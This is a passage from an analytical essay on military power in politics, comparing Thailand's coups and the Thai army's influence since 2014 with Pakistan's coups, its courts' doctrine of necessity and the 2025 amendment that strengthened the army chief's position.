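The junta's legislature also passed an Internal Security Act. The prime minister still directed the internal security command, but Chambers notes that soldiers and sympathetic bureaucrats outnumbered civilians on its board. Pawakapan argues that the army's role in internal security was one way it weakened elected governments.

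### Changing the government without a coup in 2008

The yellow-shirted protesters returned in 2008 and occupied the prime minister's offices and both of Bangkok's international airports. The army refused to remove them. Its chief, General Anupong Paochinda, publicly told the prime minister to resign or call an election, and the prime minister refused. On 2 December the Constitutional Court dissolved the ruling party for electoral fraud. Army leaders then met politicians and helped assemble a majority for Abhisit Vejjajiva of the Democrat Party.

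Anupong behaved like one of Nordlinger's moderators, and he avoided the blame that follows a coup. But the army had publicly taken a side. In 2010, Thaksin's supporters, the Red Shirts, occupied part of Bangkok to demand an election, and the army dispersed them by force. More than 90 people died during the protests. The next year, voters gave Thaksin's sister, Yingluck, a majority.

### The coup of 2014

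In November 2013 Yingluck's party tried to pass an amnesty that would have cancelled Thaksin's conviction for abuse of power. Suthep Thaugsuban, a former deputy prime minister, led huge demonstrations in Bangkok. His movement, the People's Democratic Reform Committee, wanted an unelected council to reform politics before any election. Many of its supporters were upper or middle class. The protests cost more than 10 million baht a day, so Panduprasert doubts that small donations paid for them.

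Yingluck called an election for February 2014, but protesters blocked many polling stations and the Constitutional Court annulled the result. In May the court removed her from office. Prayut declared martial law on 20 May, called the rival parties to talks, and seized power on 22 May when they could not agree.

He said he had to stop the violence, which had killed 28 people, and restore order. The army had contributed to the disorder by declaring itself neutral when protesters seized government buildings. Panduprasert quotes a retired general close to Thaksin who believed that the same people had organised each crisis to create a pretext for a coup. Others, including McCargo, took the army's six-month delay as a sign of reluctance. The delay could also mean that the generals wanted to be sure of success. One serving officer said the 2006 plan had been so poor that troops loyal to Thaksin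 might have fought back.

The king endorsed Prayut within four days. The junta repealed the constitution except for the chapter on the monarchy.

| Coup | Main civilian support | Palace's part | Time to next election | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Passive acceptance in Bangkok | Endorsed the coup; ended Suchinda's government in 1992 | 13 months | Appointed Senate; unelected prime minister allowed |
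| 2006 | People's Alliance for Democracy | King had refused to dismiss Thaksin; Prem questioned the army's duty to the government; king received the coup leaders | 15 months | Thaksin's party dissolved; half-appointed Senate; officers control promotions |
| 2014 | People's Democratic Reform Committee | Endorsed the coup | 58 months | Emergency powers for the junta; local elections suspended; new constitution in 2017 |

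### The "wasted" coup and the decision to stay

Thaksin's opponents called the 2006 coup *sia khong*, meaning that the generals had wasted their chance. The generals had banned his party and rewritten the constitution, yet his allies won the next two elections. According to Panduprasert, who interviewed eight officers and several politicians in 2015 and 2016, the leaders of the 2014 coup were determined not to repeat that failure.

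One officer close to the new junta said Sonthi had been cowardly to refuse to lead the government himself. A retired officer who had taken part in the 2006 coup said Sonthi deeply regretted not becoming prime minister. Prayut took the post in August 2014, put commanders in charge of ministries and chaired at least 15 committees on economic policy. Article 44 of his interim charter let him issue almost any directive in the name of public order or reform. He repeatedly postponed the election.

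The events of 1992 could have taught him the opposite, that a general who holds on to power may provoke an uprising. The new junta tried to prevent one by detaining critics and trying civilians in military courts. The Red Shirts hardly resisted. Panduprasert considers a theory that Thaksin had made a deal with the generals to protect his family's businesses, but treats it cautiously because nobody has confirmed it.

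The interviews are good evidence of how officers explained their decision, but those closest to the junta had reason to present a long stay as careful planning. The king's health is another possible explanation. Bhumibol was 86 at the time of the coup and died in October 2016, and the generals probably wanted to be in office when his much less popular son succeeded him. Both reasons led them to postpone an election that Thaksin's party might win, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

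### Whether the army was guarding the crown

An army that intervened only to protect the king would act when the monarchy was in danger and follow the king's wishes when it knew them. The 1977 coup does not meet these conditions. The 2006 coup fits them poorly too, because the king had rejected an unelected prime minister five months earlier and the army then installed one. A defender of the guardian claim could answer that Prem understood what the king privately wanted, which the king's public speech did not fully convey. McCargo's account allows for this, but outsiders cannot check it.

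Threats to the commanders' careers explain the timing of two coups fairly well. In 1991 the army's leaders expected Arthit to help dismiss them. In 2006, weeks before the annual promotions, there were rumours that Thaksin would make Sonthi supreme commander, a post with a grand title but no combat troops. O'Connor compares the two coups and finds political stalemate, an affront to officers' values and a direct threat to their interests in both cases. He does not list corruption as a shared condition, although both juntas gave it as a main reason for acting.

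This explanation works less well for 2014. The promotions law protected Prayut, and he was due to retire in four months anyway. He then served nine years as prime minister, but that does not show that he staged the coup to gain that office.

Rivalry between factions mattered most before the 1990s. Officers often grouped themselves by their year at the academy, and O'Connor notes that most coups before 1991 merely replaced one military leader or faction with another. Loyalty among classmates was weaker by 2006. Thaksin had counted on Anupong, a classmate from the preparatory school for cadets, to prevent a coup, but Anupong's troops were essential to the one that took place that year.

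Officers also had money at stake. Kongkirati describes how generals before 1973 took bribes, sat on company boards and protected illegal trades. Panduprasert finds that some posts still bring large extra incomes, such as from the army's television station or cross-border smuggling, while other senior officers have almost nothing to do. This gives officers a strong reason to compete for promotion and to keep politicians out of promotion decisions. But these incomes also existed in years without coups, so they cannot explain when coups happened.

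The army gained from the 2006 coup. Defence spending rose from about 86 billion baht that year to about 143 billion in 2008. The increase is weak evidence of why the army acted, though, since almost any junta would raise its own budget.

Loyalty to the crown helps explain whom the army removed and who supported it. Thaksin's popularity threatened the king's position as protector of the poor, and the charge of disloyalty united opponents who disagreed about much else. But the coups of 2006 and 2014 were also veto coups in Huntington's sense, because parties linked to Thaksin had won every valid general election since 2001. Royalists, generals and much of the Bangkok middle class stood to lose influence to his voters, and a coup let officers defend both the monarchy and their own position.

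The 2006 coup harmed the monarchy's reputation, even if the aim was to protect it. World Politics Review's *Courting Disaster* reports that critics accused the palace of backing the coup and that criticism of the monarchy spread widely online. Cases under the law against insulting the royal family rose from 30 in 2005 to 478 in 2010.

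## Thailand since 2014: military influence without a new coup

The Thai army has not seized power since 2014. General Prayut Chan-ocha's junta gave way to an elected parliament in 2019, and Pheu Thai, the party of Thaksin Shinawatra, led the government from 2023 to 2025. During that time, officers still chose their own commanders, and in 2025 they ran a border war with Cambodia largely without direction from the cabinet. Judges removed two Pheu Thai prime ministers, and Bhumjaithai, a royalist party on good terms with the generals, took over in September 2025 and won the election of February 2026.

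### The appointed Senate and its vote on the prime minister

The junta's constitution came into force in 2017. Under its transitional sections, which appear in Constitute Project's *Thailand 2017* (2017), the king appointed 250 senators for five years on the junta's advice. The junta picked 50 of them from a list of 200 the Election Commission supplied, and 194 from a list its own committee drew up. The other six were the heads of the army, navy, air force, police and supreme command, and the permanent secretary of the defence ministry.

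For five years these senators joined the 500 elected members of the House in choosing the prime minister. A candidate needed more than half of the combined total, or 376 votes. If the senators voted together, their candidate needed only 126 votes in the House, while a candidate they opposed needed about three-quarters of it.

In 2019, 249 senators voted for Prayut, who stayed on as prime minister. In 2023 the reformist Move Forward Party won the most seats, but only 13 senators supported its leader, and he did not get enough votes to become prime minister. Pheu Thai then formed a government with conservative parties, including some that former junta leaders had led or inspired.

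The senators also monitored the junta's "national reform" programme, and the cabinet had to report to parliament on it every three months. If the senators held up a bill that excused officials from punishment for misconduct, it needed two-thirds of both houses to pass. A separate, permanent section declared all the junta's orders lawful and constitutional.

The Senate's power to vote on the prime minister expired in 2024. The 200 senators who replaced the junta's appointees won their seats in a contest among candidates from different occupations. Chambers, in a chapter of *Asia in 2025* (2026), says Bhumjaithai controls at least half of them. They can still block changes to the constitution, because any amendment needs the support of one-third of the Senate. A parliamentary committee proposed dropping this rule for future amendments, but on 11 December 2025 a joint sitting restored it with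 the help of Bhumjaithai's members, according to The Star's *House in chaos as Bhumjaithai breaks with People's Party* (2025). The army no longer chooses the senators, so it depends on a friendly party to use this veto.

### The Constitutional Court

The Constitutional Court has nine judges, whose appointments need the Senate's approval. The 2017 constitution kept the existing judges in office. The Election Commission may ask the court to dissolve a party, and one-tenth of the members of either house may start a case to remove a prime minister. Ministers must be manifestly honest and must not have seriously broken ethical standards, a test that gives the judges wide discretion.

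| Date | Decision | Ground | Who brought the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Dissolved Thai Raksa Chart, an ally of Thaksin | Nominated the king's sister for prime minister | Election Commission |
| February 2020 | Dissolved Future Forward | Took an illegal loan from its leader | Election Commission |
| August 2024 | Dissolved Move Forward, Future Forward's successor | Campaigned to amend the law against insulting the monarchy | Election Commission |
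| August 2024 | Removed Srettha Thavisin of Pheu Thai, 5–4 | Gave a cabinet post to a man who had been in prison | 40 senators appointed under the junta |
| August 2025 | Removed Paetongtarn Shinawatra of Pheu Thai, 6–3 | Broke ethical rules in a telephone call with Cambodia's former leader | 36 senators |

In September 2022 the court ruled by six to three that Prayut had not reached the eight-year limit on a prime minister's time in office. He had held the post since August 2014, but the judges counted only from the start of the 2017 constitution.

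There is no public evidence that commanders asked for any of these rulings, and the charges concerned the monarchy, party finance and ethics, not the army's powers. But Move Forward wanted to reduce those powers, and the court dissolved it and banned its leaders from politics for ten years. Most of its members of parliament then joined the new People's Party, which has continued to campaign for military reform.

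### Martial law and the internal security command

The Martial Law Act of 1914 lets a local army commander declare martial law in case of war or unrest without asking the cabinet. Soldiers may then detain people without charge and censor communications. Tattep Ruangprapaikitseree, an exiled activist, writes in Prachatai English that only the king or the military can lift martial law. Prayut declared it two days before his coup. The army used it again in July 2025, first in parts of two provinces near Cambodia and then in all the border districts.

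The Internal Security Act of 2008 gives the cabinet more say, because the Internal Security Operations Command needs its approval to impose curfews, restrict gatherings or increase surveillance. Civilian governments have used the act too, including Yingluck Shinawatra's during the Bangkok protests of 2013. The army values the command mainly because it gives soldiers a permanent role in domestic affairs. The command's tasks grew in late 2025, when Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul told it to fight cross-border crime and the online fraud centres that had spread along Thailand's borders.

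### Promotions, the palace and the Defence Council

In 2024, for the first time in eleven years, a civilian government presided over a full annual reshuffle of officers. The reshuffle tested the 2008 law that let commanders control promotions. *Military Appointments as Guardian Tactic against Civilian Control* (Chambers, 2024) says Pheu Thai wanted General Ukrit Buntanon to lead the army, reportedly because Thaksin thought he would be easy to influence. The commanders instead moved Ukrit to the supreme command, which has little power, and General Pana Klaewplaudtuk became army chief. Military factions that usually compete for posts had united to keep the governing party out.

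The palace has also gained influence over military appointments. In 2018 King Vajiralongkorn, who took the throne in 2016, set up a group of officers known as the Red Rim, after the red neckline of the shirts they wear under their uniforms. Officers join by invitation and complete a demanding three-month course, and only members can hold the most senior army commands. A 2019 royal decree put elite army regiments directly under the king, outside the defence ministry's chain of command.

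The 2008 law also requires the defence minister to follow the Defence Council's resolutions on the budget, military policy, mobilisation and command. Chambers reports in Fulcrum's *Thailand's Defence Budget* that 23 senior officers and six civilians sit on the council. The prime minister can overrule the council, but doing so would cause a serious quarrel with the commanders.

Chambers writes that since 2008 the military has always received the budget it wanted. This is hard to reconcile with his own report that the budget fell in 2023, after Pheu Thai took office. The council seems to give officers a strong position in budget negotiations without guaranteeing them the budget they want.

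### Attempts to make coups harder by law

Thai law punishes the overthrow of a government with death or life imprisonment, but successful juntas give themselves amnesties. Reformers have therefore looked for ways to stop plotters early. In April 2024 Sutin Klungsaeng, then Pheu Thai's defence minister, proposed a law under which the prime minister could suspend officers planning a coup. The prime minister would first need the cabinet's approval, according to Bangkok Post's *Anti-coup safeguard may become law*.

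The Defence Council approved an amended draft that August. The Bangkok Post's *Council gives PM nod to suspend any coup plotters* quotes a ministry official as saying that no armed forces leader had opposed it. The draft set stricter qualifications for generals, but officers had less reason to fear it than the bill that followed.

In December 2024 Prayut Siripanich, a Pheu Thai member of parliament, proposed a bill under which a committee appointed by the cabinet would choose generals. The bill would also make the prime minister chairman of the Defence Council, ban the use of troops to seize power and let officers refuse orders to take part in a coup (Bangkok Post, *Pheu Thai bill 'to curb coups'*).

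Pheu Thai's coalition partners stopped the military reform bill. Anutin, whose Bhumjaithai party was then in the coalition, said that the law would not prevent a coup and that politicians usually create the conditions for one, according to Bangkok Post's *Anutin says no to coup bill*. Two other conservative parties also objected. Paetongtarn, the prime minister, said the government did not intend to meddle in military affairs. Her father, Thaksin, thought that regulatory changes would be enough and that the era of coups was over, as Khaosod English's *Thai Political Stability in Focus as Military Reform Bill Withdrawn* (2024) reported. The sponsor withdrew the bill for revision.

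Anutin's objection is reasonable, since officers who are ready to abolish a constitution will not obey an ordinary law. But it does not apply to promotions, which decide who commands the troops in Bangkok. Turkey's government gained much of its control over the army by changing the promotions board. Doing the same in Thailand would be risky, because threats to commanders' careers helped cause the coups of 1991 and 2006.

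Later efforts to limit the army's privileges also failed. In March 2025 a joint sitting of parliament rejected a People's Party bill to move corruption cases against officers from military to civilian courts, according to The Nation's *Bill to transfer corruption cases from martial court voted down* (2025).

On 2 September 2026 the House passed the cabinet's defence ministry bill by 434 votes to none, but the bill dealt largely with planning. Thairath's *Parliament Approves 2nd-3rd Readings of Defense Ministry Bill Draft by Cabinet* (2026) reports that two People's Party members wanted elected ministers to have the final word. One complained that the Defence Council could turn the minister into a puppet of the generals. The reviewing committee had kept most of the cabinet's text.

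### The border war of 2025

Thailand and Cambodia dispute parts of their border, including land around several ancient temples. After a skirmish killed a Cambodian soldier on 28 May 2025, Paetongtarn called for calm. Lieutenant General Boonsin Padklang, the army's commander in the north-east, announced that he would recognise only a Thai map of the border, although the two countries' joint boundary commission used a different one. The army also began a publicity campaign with the slogan that Thais love peace but are not cowards in war.

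Chambers describes these weeks as growing defiance of civilian control, but some of his evidence can be interpreted differently. He counts the army's decision to limit border crossings' opening hours on 7 June as defiance. Supalak Ganjanakhundee, an adviser to the House's military affairs committee, writes in Fulcrum's *Thailand's Post-Authoritarian Praetorianism* that the National Security Council had authorised the border controls. Paetongtarn had held a meeting of that council the day before.

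Chambers also had a personal reason to distrust the army. In March 2025 a regional army officer accused him of insulting the monarchy. He spent a night in prison and left Thailand in May after the authorities dropped the charges.

On 15 June Paetongtarn phoned Hun Sen, Cambodia's former prime minister and an old friend of her father's. She called him "Uncle" and told him that Boonsin was on "the opposite side" and only wanted to look cool. The Cambodians had recorded the call, and it soon leaked. Bhumjaithai left the coalition on 18 June, and nationalists called the prime minister a traitor.

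Many Thais now feared a coup. On 19 June Pana's spokesman said that the army would uphold democracy with the king as head of state, and that Thais must unite (The Star's *Thai Army chief reaffirms commitment to democracy and national sovereignty, urges unity* (2025)). In a poll of 1,310 people that month, 62.5 percent trusted the armed forces most to handle the conflict with Cambodia, while 12 percent highly trusted the government. Because the poll was about that conflict, it does not show that people wanted the army to govern.

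The Constitutional Court suspended Paetongtarn on 1 July, and an acting prime minister took over. A cabinet reshuffle the same day, after Bhumjaithai's departure, left the post of defence minister vacant. A committee under the deputy defence minister, General Nattaphon Nakphanit, took charge of the crisis and gave regional commanders authority over operations. Nattaphon was close to Prayut, the former junta leader, and owed his post to a pro-Prayut party. After landmines injured Thai soldiers in mid-July, Boonsin threatened to retaliate and said, "There is no need to wait for orders from the government." Pana supported him.

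Heavy fighting began on 24 July. Civilian leaders agreed a ceasefire for 28 July, but the shooting stopped only after senior officers from both countries met the next day. Chambers concludes that no truce could hold without the Thai army's approval. Fighting resumed in December and ended with another agreement on the 27th. Thai PBS World's *Buri Ram connection shapes cabinet's defense portfolio* reports that the July and December clashes killed 43 Thai soldiers and 18 civilians, and drove at least 300,000 people from their homes.

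The war restored much of the standing the army had lost under Prayut. In 2016, under the junta, the historian Nidhi Eoseewong had asked, "Why do we need the military?" Supalak argues that the border fighting gave the army an answer and made it harder for the People's Party to argue for reform. The army promoted its own version of events through broadcasters and social media, and celebrities repeated it.

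The court removed Paetongtarn on 29 August, so the army did not need a coup to get rid of her. A week later the House elected Anutin prime minister by 311 votes to 152. The People's Party voted for him without joining his government, in return for promises of an early election and help changing the constitution. In December his party, Bhumjaithai, broke its promise on the constitution by voting to keep the senators' veto.

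### Anutin's government and the reshuffle of 2026

Anutin let the army decide policy on the Cambodian border and run the campaign against the insurgency in the far south as it saw fit. Pheu Thai had tried to bring that campaign under civilian direction. Nationalist feeling about the war with Cambodia then helped Bhumjaithai win the February 2026 election. In *Thailand's Royalist Right Turn*, the political scientist Pongsudhirak calls the result a decisive victory over the People's Party that returned the old guard to power. He also warns that voters may turn against the establishment if the economy does not recover.

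In June 2026 Anutin asked parliament for a defence budget of 203.4 billion baht for the next financial year, only about half a percent less than the year before, while the government was cutting spending elsewhere. He also approved money for volunteer soldiers and a secret defence fund that parliament cannot examine. Chambers sees this generosity partly as insurance against a coup. But a government that had just fought a neighbour also had ordinary reasons to spend on defence, and the increases after the July fighting were popular.

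Anutin's choice of defence minister also pleased the commanders. Adul Boonthamcharoen, a retired lieutenant general, was in Class 26 of the school that prepares cadets for the military and police academies, along with Pana, all the army's regional commanders and the air force chief. Chambers says Anutin chose Adul to satisfy them. Thai PBS World gives more weight to Adul's forty-year friendship with Newin Chidchob, Anutin's political mentor, and notes that Adul and Anutin took a course together at the National Defence College. On that account, the appointment also gave the party someone it trusted in the ministry.

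Class 26 gained more posts in September. The cabinet made General Chaiyapruk Duangpraphat, another member, secretary-general of the National Security Council, according to Muhamad's *Thailand lantik pegawai baharu bagi jawatan Setiausaha Agung Majlis Keselamatan Negara* (2026). On 11 September the king approved 805 military appointments that left class members in charge of all three services, according to Bangkokbiznews' *โปรดเกล้าฯ 'โผทหาร' 805 ตำแหน่ง* (2026).

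Chambers's study of the reshuffle, whose main findings appear in Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Monarchy, police and military* (2026), describes armed forces that are highly independent of elected officials but whose promotions are still political, depending on classmates, units and personal connections. He thinks the reshuffle shows Pana's growing influence and the "acquiescence of palace advisors". In the police, by contrast, he expects officers with royal connections to hold the leading posts until at least 2036.

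### Allies in government or control by the palace

One explanation for the absence of a coup is that the army no longer needs one. Judges remove prime ministers whom conservatives distrust, friendly parties block reform bills, and the 2008 law keeps politicians out of military promotions. This explanation fits 2023–25 well, but the army had the same law and much the same court in May 2014, when Prayut seized power fifteen days after the judges removed Yingluck.

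The difference was that in 2008 and 2025 a conservative politician could put together a House majority after the court ruled. In May 2014 there was no House, because the court had annulled the election, and another vote would probably have returned Yingluck's party to power. A court ruling therefore seems to replace a coup only when the army's allies can form the next government. Those allies have not needed the court's help since February 2026, but a future People's Party majority could recreate the conditions of 2014.

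Another explanation is that the army has become subordinate to the palace and cannot decide for itself when to intervene. The regiments the king took over in 2019 include units based in Bangkok, so a coup leader would need their help or at least their neutrality. In the summary of his talk *Thailand's Military*, Chambers ranks the army as the country's second most powerful institution, behind the monarchy. If the palace decides when the army intervenes, the army is no longer the kind of arbiter Stepan described in Brazil.

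The evidence for this view is mixed. In June 2025 a royal party that included a privy councillor took gifts to soldiers on the border and met Boonsin. Chambers interprets the visit as support for the army's hard line, though a royal household might send gifts to troops in any border crisis. In the 2024 reshuffle, the commanders and the palace wanted the same people, so the result does not show whose wishes mattered more. Chambers also suggests that the Red Rim may be losing importance because so many senior officers now belong to it. For 2026 he uses the word "acquiescence", which implies that Pana took the lead and the palace's advisers accepted his choices.

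The two explanations are compatible, since an army under royal control could also find a coup unnecessary while its allies govern. The first is better supported for 2025, because the court rulings, party votes and appointments are public, while claims about the palace rely on anonymous sources and guesses about the king's wishes. A dispute between the palace and Class 26 would provide better evidence. Pana must retire on 30 September 2027, and Bangkokbiznews reports that he has already placed two possible successors in the army's top five posts. If the king chose someone whom Pana's circle opposed and the army accepted him, the case for palace control would be much stronger.

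## Pakistan: from repeated coups to a constitutional position for the army

Generals governed Pakistan for about 33 of its first 61 years, but the army has not seized power since 1999. In November 2025 an elected parliament amended the constitution to put the army chief in command of all the armed forces. The amendment also gave the current chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, immunity from prosecution for life. Turkish and Thai juntas wrote their armies' privileges into law themselves, whereas Munir received his from civilians in office.

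### The coups of 1958, 1977 and 1999

President Iskander Mirza began Pakistan's first coup on 7 October 1958, a few months before the country's first national election was due, when he abolished the constitution and put the army chief, Ayub Khan, in charge of martial law. Ayub forced him out twenty days later. Andreopoulos recounts in *For Pakistan’s army, with greater power comes greater impunity* that Ayub's regime banned parties, jailed politicians and took control of the press. In March 1969, after months of protests, Ayub handed power to General Yahya Khan, although his own constitution named the speaker of the assembly as his successor. Yahya lost power in December 1971, after India defeated his army and East Pakistan became Bangladesh.

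General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto on 5 July 1977. The opposition had accused Bhutto of rigging an election that March, and months of riots had followed. Zia promised a new election within ninety days but held none until 1985, when he barred parties from taking part. The state hanged Bhutto in 1979, after a murder trial that the Supreme Court found unfair in 2024.

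The coup of 12 October 1999 began when Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf. The two men had blamed each other for that summer's failed military operation against India at Kargil, in Kashmir. Musharraf was flying home from Sri Lanka when Sharif dismissed him, and officials tried to stop his plane from landing. Officers loyal to Musharraf took over the government within hours.

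### The doctrine of necessity

Under the doctrine of necessity, an act that is normally illegal becomes lawful if it is needed to save the state. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir brought the doctrine into Pakistani constitutional law in 1955, after the governor-general had dissolved the assembly that was drafting a constitution. Munir held that the governor-general's emergency measures were valid only until a new assembly could consider them.

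Chief Justice Munir dropped the limit in 1958. In *State v. Dosso*, he relied on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's theory that a successful revolution creates a new legal order. On this reasoning, a coup becomes lawful by succeeding, so judges have no grounds for setting conditions on it. The court ruled on 27 October, and Ayub removed Mirza that night.

The Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in 1972, in the case of Asma Jilani, and called Yahya Khan a usurper. By then he had been out of power for four months. When judges next faced a general in office, they returned to necessity:

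- **Nusrat Bhutto's case (November 1977).** The court validated Zia's coup as a temporary departure from the constitution. He could do whatever was necessary for public order and for holding elections, and could even amend the constitution, but courts kept the power to review his actions. The judges relied on his promise of an election without setting a date.
- **Zafar Ali Shah's case (May 2000).** The court gave Musharraf three years from the date of the coup to hold an election. He could amend the constitution but not its basic features, which the judges listed as judicial independence, federalism and parliamentary government with Islamic provisions.

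In 1981 Zia ended judicial review of his actions and required judges to take a new oath. Anwarul Haq, the chief justice who had led the court in 1977, refused and lost his post. Musharraf demanded a similar oath in January 2000, before the court heard the case against him, and six of its thirteen judges refused. He met the election deadline by holding a vote on 10 October 2002, but stayed on as army chief until late 2007 and as president until 2008.

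A judge could defend these rulings by arguing that a general would have ignored a refusal, while conditional approval at least set him a deadline. The 2002 election offers some support for that argument. But the rulings also gave officers good reason to expect that the courts would legalize the next coup, and the judges could not enforce their conditions.

The Supreme Court changed course after Musharraf fell from power. In 2009 it declared his second suspension of the constitution, in November 2007, illegal. In 2010 parliament added a clause to Article 6, on high treason, that forbids any court to validate the overthrow of the constitution. A special court sentenced Musharraf to death for treason in 2019, in his absence. He died abroad in 2023.

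### Article 58(2)(b): removal without a coup

Before Zia lifted martial law in 1985, he obtained a lawful way to remove governments. The Eighth Amendment, passed by parliament that year, added Article 58(2)(b) to the constitution. The president could now dissolve the National Assembly, and so dismiss the cabinet, without the prime minister's advice if he judged that the government could not be carried on according to the constitution and that an election was necessary. The power resembled the one Brazil's emperors had held, and presidents used it four times.

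| Date | President | Prime minister dismissed | Supreme Court's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1988 | Zia-ul-Haq | Muhammad Khan Junejo | Illegal, but assembly not restored |
| August 1990 | Ghulam Ishaq Khan | Benazir Bhutto | Upheld |
| April 1993 | Ghulam Ishaq Khan | Nawaz Sharif | Illegal; Sharif restored in May |
| November 1996 | Farooq Leghari | Benazir Bhutto | Upheld |

Zia was both president and army chief when he died in a plane crash in August 1988. His successor as army chief, Aslam Beg, later said that he had sent the judges a message against restoring Junejo's assembly. After Zia, a civilian president signed each order dismissing a government, but he could hardly act without the army's consent. Pakistanis called the president, the prime minister and the army chief the "troika". Benazir Bhutto, the daughter of the prime minister Zia had overthrown, quarrelled with the generals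 over senior appointments before her first dismissal. The army's intelligence service then paid her opponents in the 1990 election, and in 2012 the Supreme Court found that Beg and the service's former head had acted illegally.

In 1993 a court victory was not enough to keep Sharif in office without the army's support. The judges restored him by ten votes to one, but he and the president kept fighting for control of the provinces. In July the army chief, Abdul Waheed Kakar, persuaded both men to resign. No soldier took office, and Kakar's role was close to that of Nordlinger's moderators.

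Sharif had the power repealed in 1997, after winning a large majority. Musharraf brought it back by decree in 2002, and parliament confirmed it the next year with a requirement that the president refer any dissolution to the Supreme Court. Parliament repealed it again in 2010.

Defenders called the article a safety valve, because it let a president end a crisis that might otherwise have led to martial law. No coup succeeded while it was in force, and one came two and a half years after the first repeal. But Sharif's attempt to dismiss Musharraf is enough to explain the timing of that coup, and the army has not seized power since the second repeal. The article also made it easy for the army's allies to remove prime ministers, which may be why no elected government of that period finished its term.

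### Officers' beliefs and officers' money

Aqil Shah develops his argument about officers' professional beliefs in *The Army and Democracy* (2014), which draws on military documents and more than a hundred interviews with officers, politicians and civil servants. His explanation starts with the war over Kashmir in 1947–48. Pakistan's first leaders feared that India would destroy the new state, so they gave the army most of the budget and let it run its own affairs. They also tried to impose unity on a country divided by language and region, and East Pakistanis resisted. Officers came to see domestic opposition as a weakness that India could exploit.

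Pakistani officers developed what Shah calls a "tutelary" outlook, the belief that the army must supervise politicians until they are fit to govern. This outlook was passed on in staff colleges, where officers studied politics and economics as parts of national security, much as Brazilian officers did at the Superior War College, and were taught that civilians were corrupt and incompetent. An officer with these beliefs obeys a government only if he thinks it is governing well.

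Ayesha Siddiqa's *Military Inc.* (2007) emphasises money more. She describes a large military economy outside the defence budget, including foundations that own fertiliser, cement and banking businesses, housing estates in the main cities, and farmland that the state grants to officers. Senior officers benefit most. In her account, they need political influence to protect these assets from taxes, auditors and competitors, and they use the influence to acquire more.

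Shah's account, which stresses the army's beliefs, explains the origins of military rule better than Siddiqa's, which stresses its businesses. The largest military foundation dates from the early 1950s, but most of the expansion came after the army had taken power, so it had much less wealth to protect in 1958. Siddiqa's account better explains why the army's influence became harder to give up. Neither account explains when coups happen, because the beliefs and the businesses were also present in years without coups.

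Shah supports his case by comparing Pakistan with India, whose army came from the same British colonial force but has never staged a coup. Indian officers learned to accept civilian supremacy. But India also had a strong ruling party and a working constitution by 1950, and Pakistan had neither. Indian officers may have obeyed partly because they had no opportunity to intervene, which is closer to Finer's explanation.

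### Making and unmaking governments since 2008

Musharraf resigned in August 2008 to avoid impeachment. The government elected that year tried to put the army's main intelligence service under the interior ministry but reversed the order within a day. The government lasted a full term, and in 2013 one elected government handed power to another for the first time. Even so, no Pakistani prime minister has completed five years in office.

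In July 2017 the Supreme Court disqualified Sharif, then prime minister for the third time, after an investigation into his family's property abroad. Two of the six investigators came from military intelligence services. Imran Khan won the 2018 election, and his opponents said the army had selected him. He fell out with the army chief, Qamar Javed Bajwa, partly over who should run the intelligence service, and in April 2022 became the first prime minister to lose office in a vote of no confidence.

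On 23 November 2022, days before he retired, Bajwa said publicly that the army had interfered in politics for seventy years, that this was unconstitutional, and that it had decided in February 2021 to stop. His admission of interference is credible because it damaged the army. His claim that the army had stopped was convenient for him, since Khan blamed him for the no-confidence vote of April 2022. Bajwa and Khan could both be right. If a coalition depends on the army to keep its smaller parties loyal, the army can bring it down by no longer intervening.

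Under Bajwa's successor, Munir, the army took a harder line. When the authorities arrested Khan in May 2023, his supporters attacked military buildings, and military courts later tried some of the attackers. Khan has been in prison since August 2023. In the February 2024 election his party could not use its symbol, yet candidates it supported won more seats than any party. Sharif's brother Shehbaz formed a government with the Bhuttos' Pakistan People's Party (PPP). In May 2025, after a brief conflict with India, that government promoted Munir to field marshal, a rank only Ayub had held before.

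### The 27th Amendment

Law Minister Azam Nazeer Tarar introduced the 27th constitutional amendment in the Senate on 8 November 2025, the day the cabinet approved it, according to ConstitutionNet's *Shifting the Scales*. It became law five days later. Arab News' *Pakistan president signs into law 27th constitutional amendment* reports that only four members voted against it in each house, but much of the opposition boycotted the vote.

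The army chief now also holds the new post of Chief of Defence Forces, above the heads of the navy and air force. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* abolishes the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, which an officer from any of the three services could hold. It also creates a commander for the nuclear forces, who must come from the army and is appointed by the prime minister on the army chief's recommendation.

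Parliament extended the service chiefs' terms from three years to five in 2024. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* then restarted Munir's term from the date of his appointment to the new post. He can therefore stay until 2030 and will be in command during the election due in 2029, as Chatham House points out in *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025).

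A five-star officer keeps his rank, privileges and uniform for life. Parliament can remove him only through the procedure for impeaching a president, which requires a two-thirds majority, while a simple majority can remove a prime minister. The amendment justifies this protection by describing such officers as "national heroes". They also have the president's immunity, which the same amendment extended from the term of office to life.

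Chatham House says the two-thirds rule protects the holder of the new command post, but under the text that protection comes with the rank of field marshal. A successor who remained a four-star general would command the same forces without it. It is less clear whether a government could end Munir's command but let him keep his rank. Tarar told the Senate that field marshal is a title, whereas army chief is an appointment with a five-year term (Dawn's *How does the 27th Constitutional Amendment Bill change the military leadership structure?*), which suggests the two can be separated. But the text bars removing a field marshal "from office", and the only office Munir holds is his command.

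A new Federal Constitutional Court took over constitutional cases, and its decisions bind the Supreme Court. The president chose its first judges on the prime minister's advice. A High Court judge who refuses a transfer to another court can now lose his post. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Musharraf could not change some features of the constitution, but no court can now impose such a limit on parliament, because courts may not question a constitutional amendment "on any ground whatsoever". Two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest.

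The amendment also adds the new court to the list of courts that may not validate a coup. Parliament thus strengthened the ban on the doctrine of necessity, but it also gave the army chief much of what earlier chiefs had needed judges to approve.

The military case for the new command, as published in South Asian Voices, is that a single commander reduces both duplication and the risk of accidental escalation from divided authority. Many countries have a joint commander for similar reasons, but pursuing these aims does not require lifetime immunity, a restarted term or a new constitutional court.

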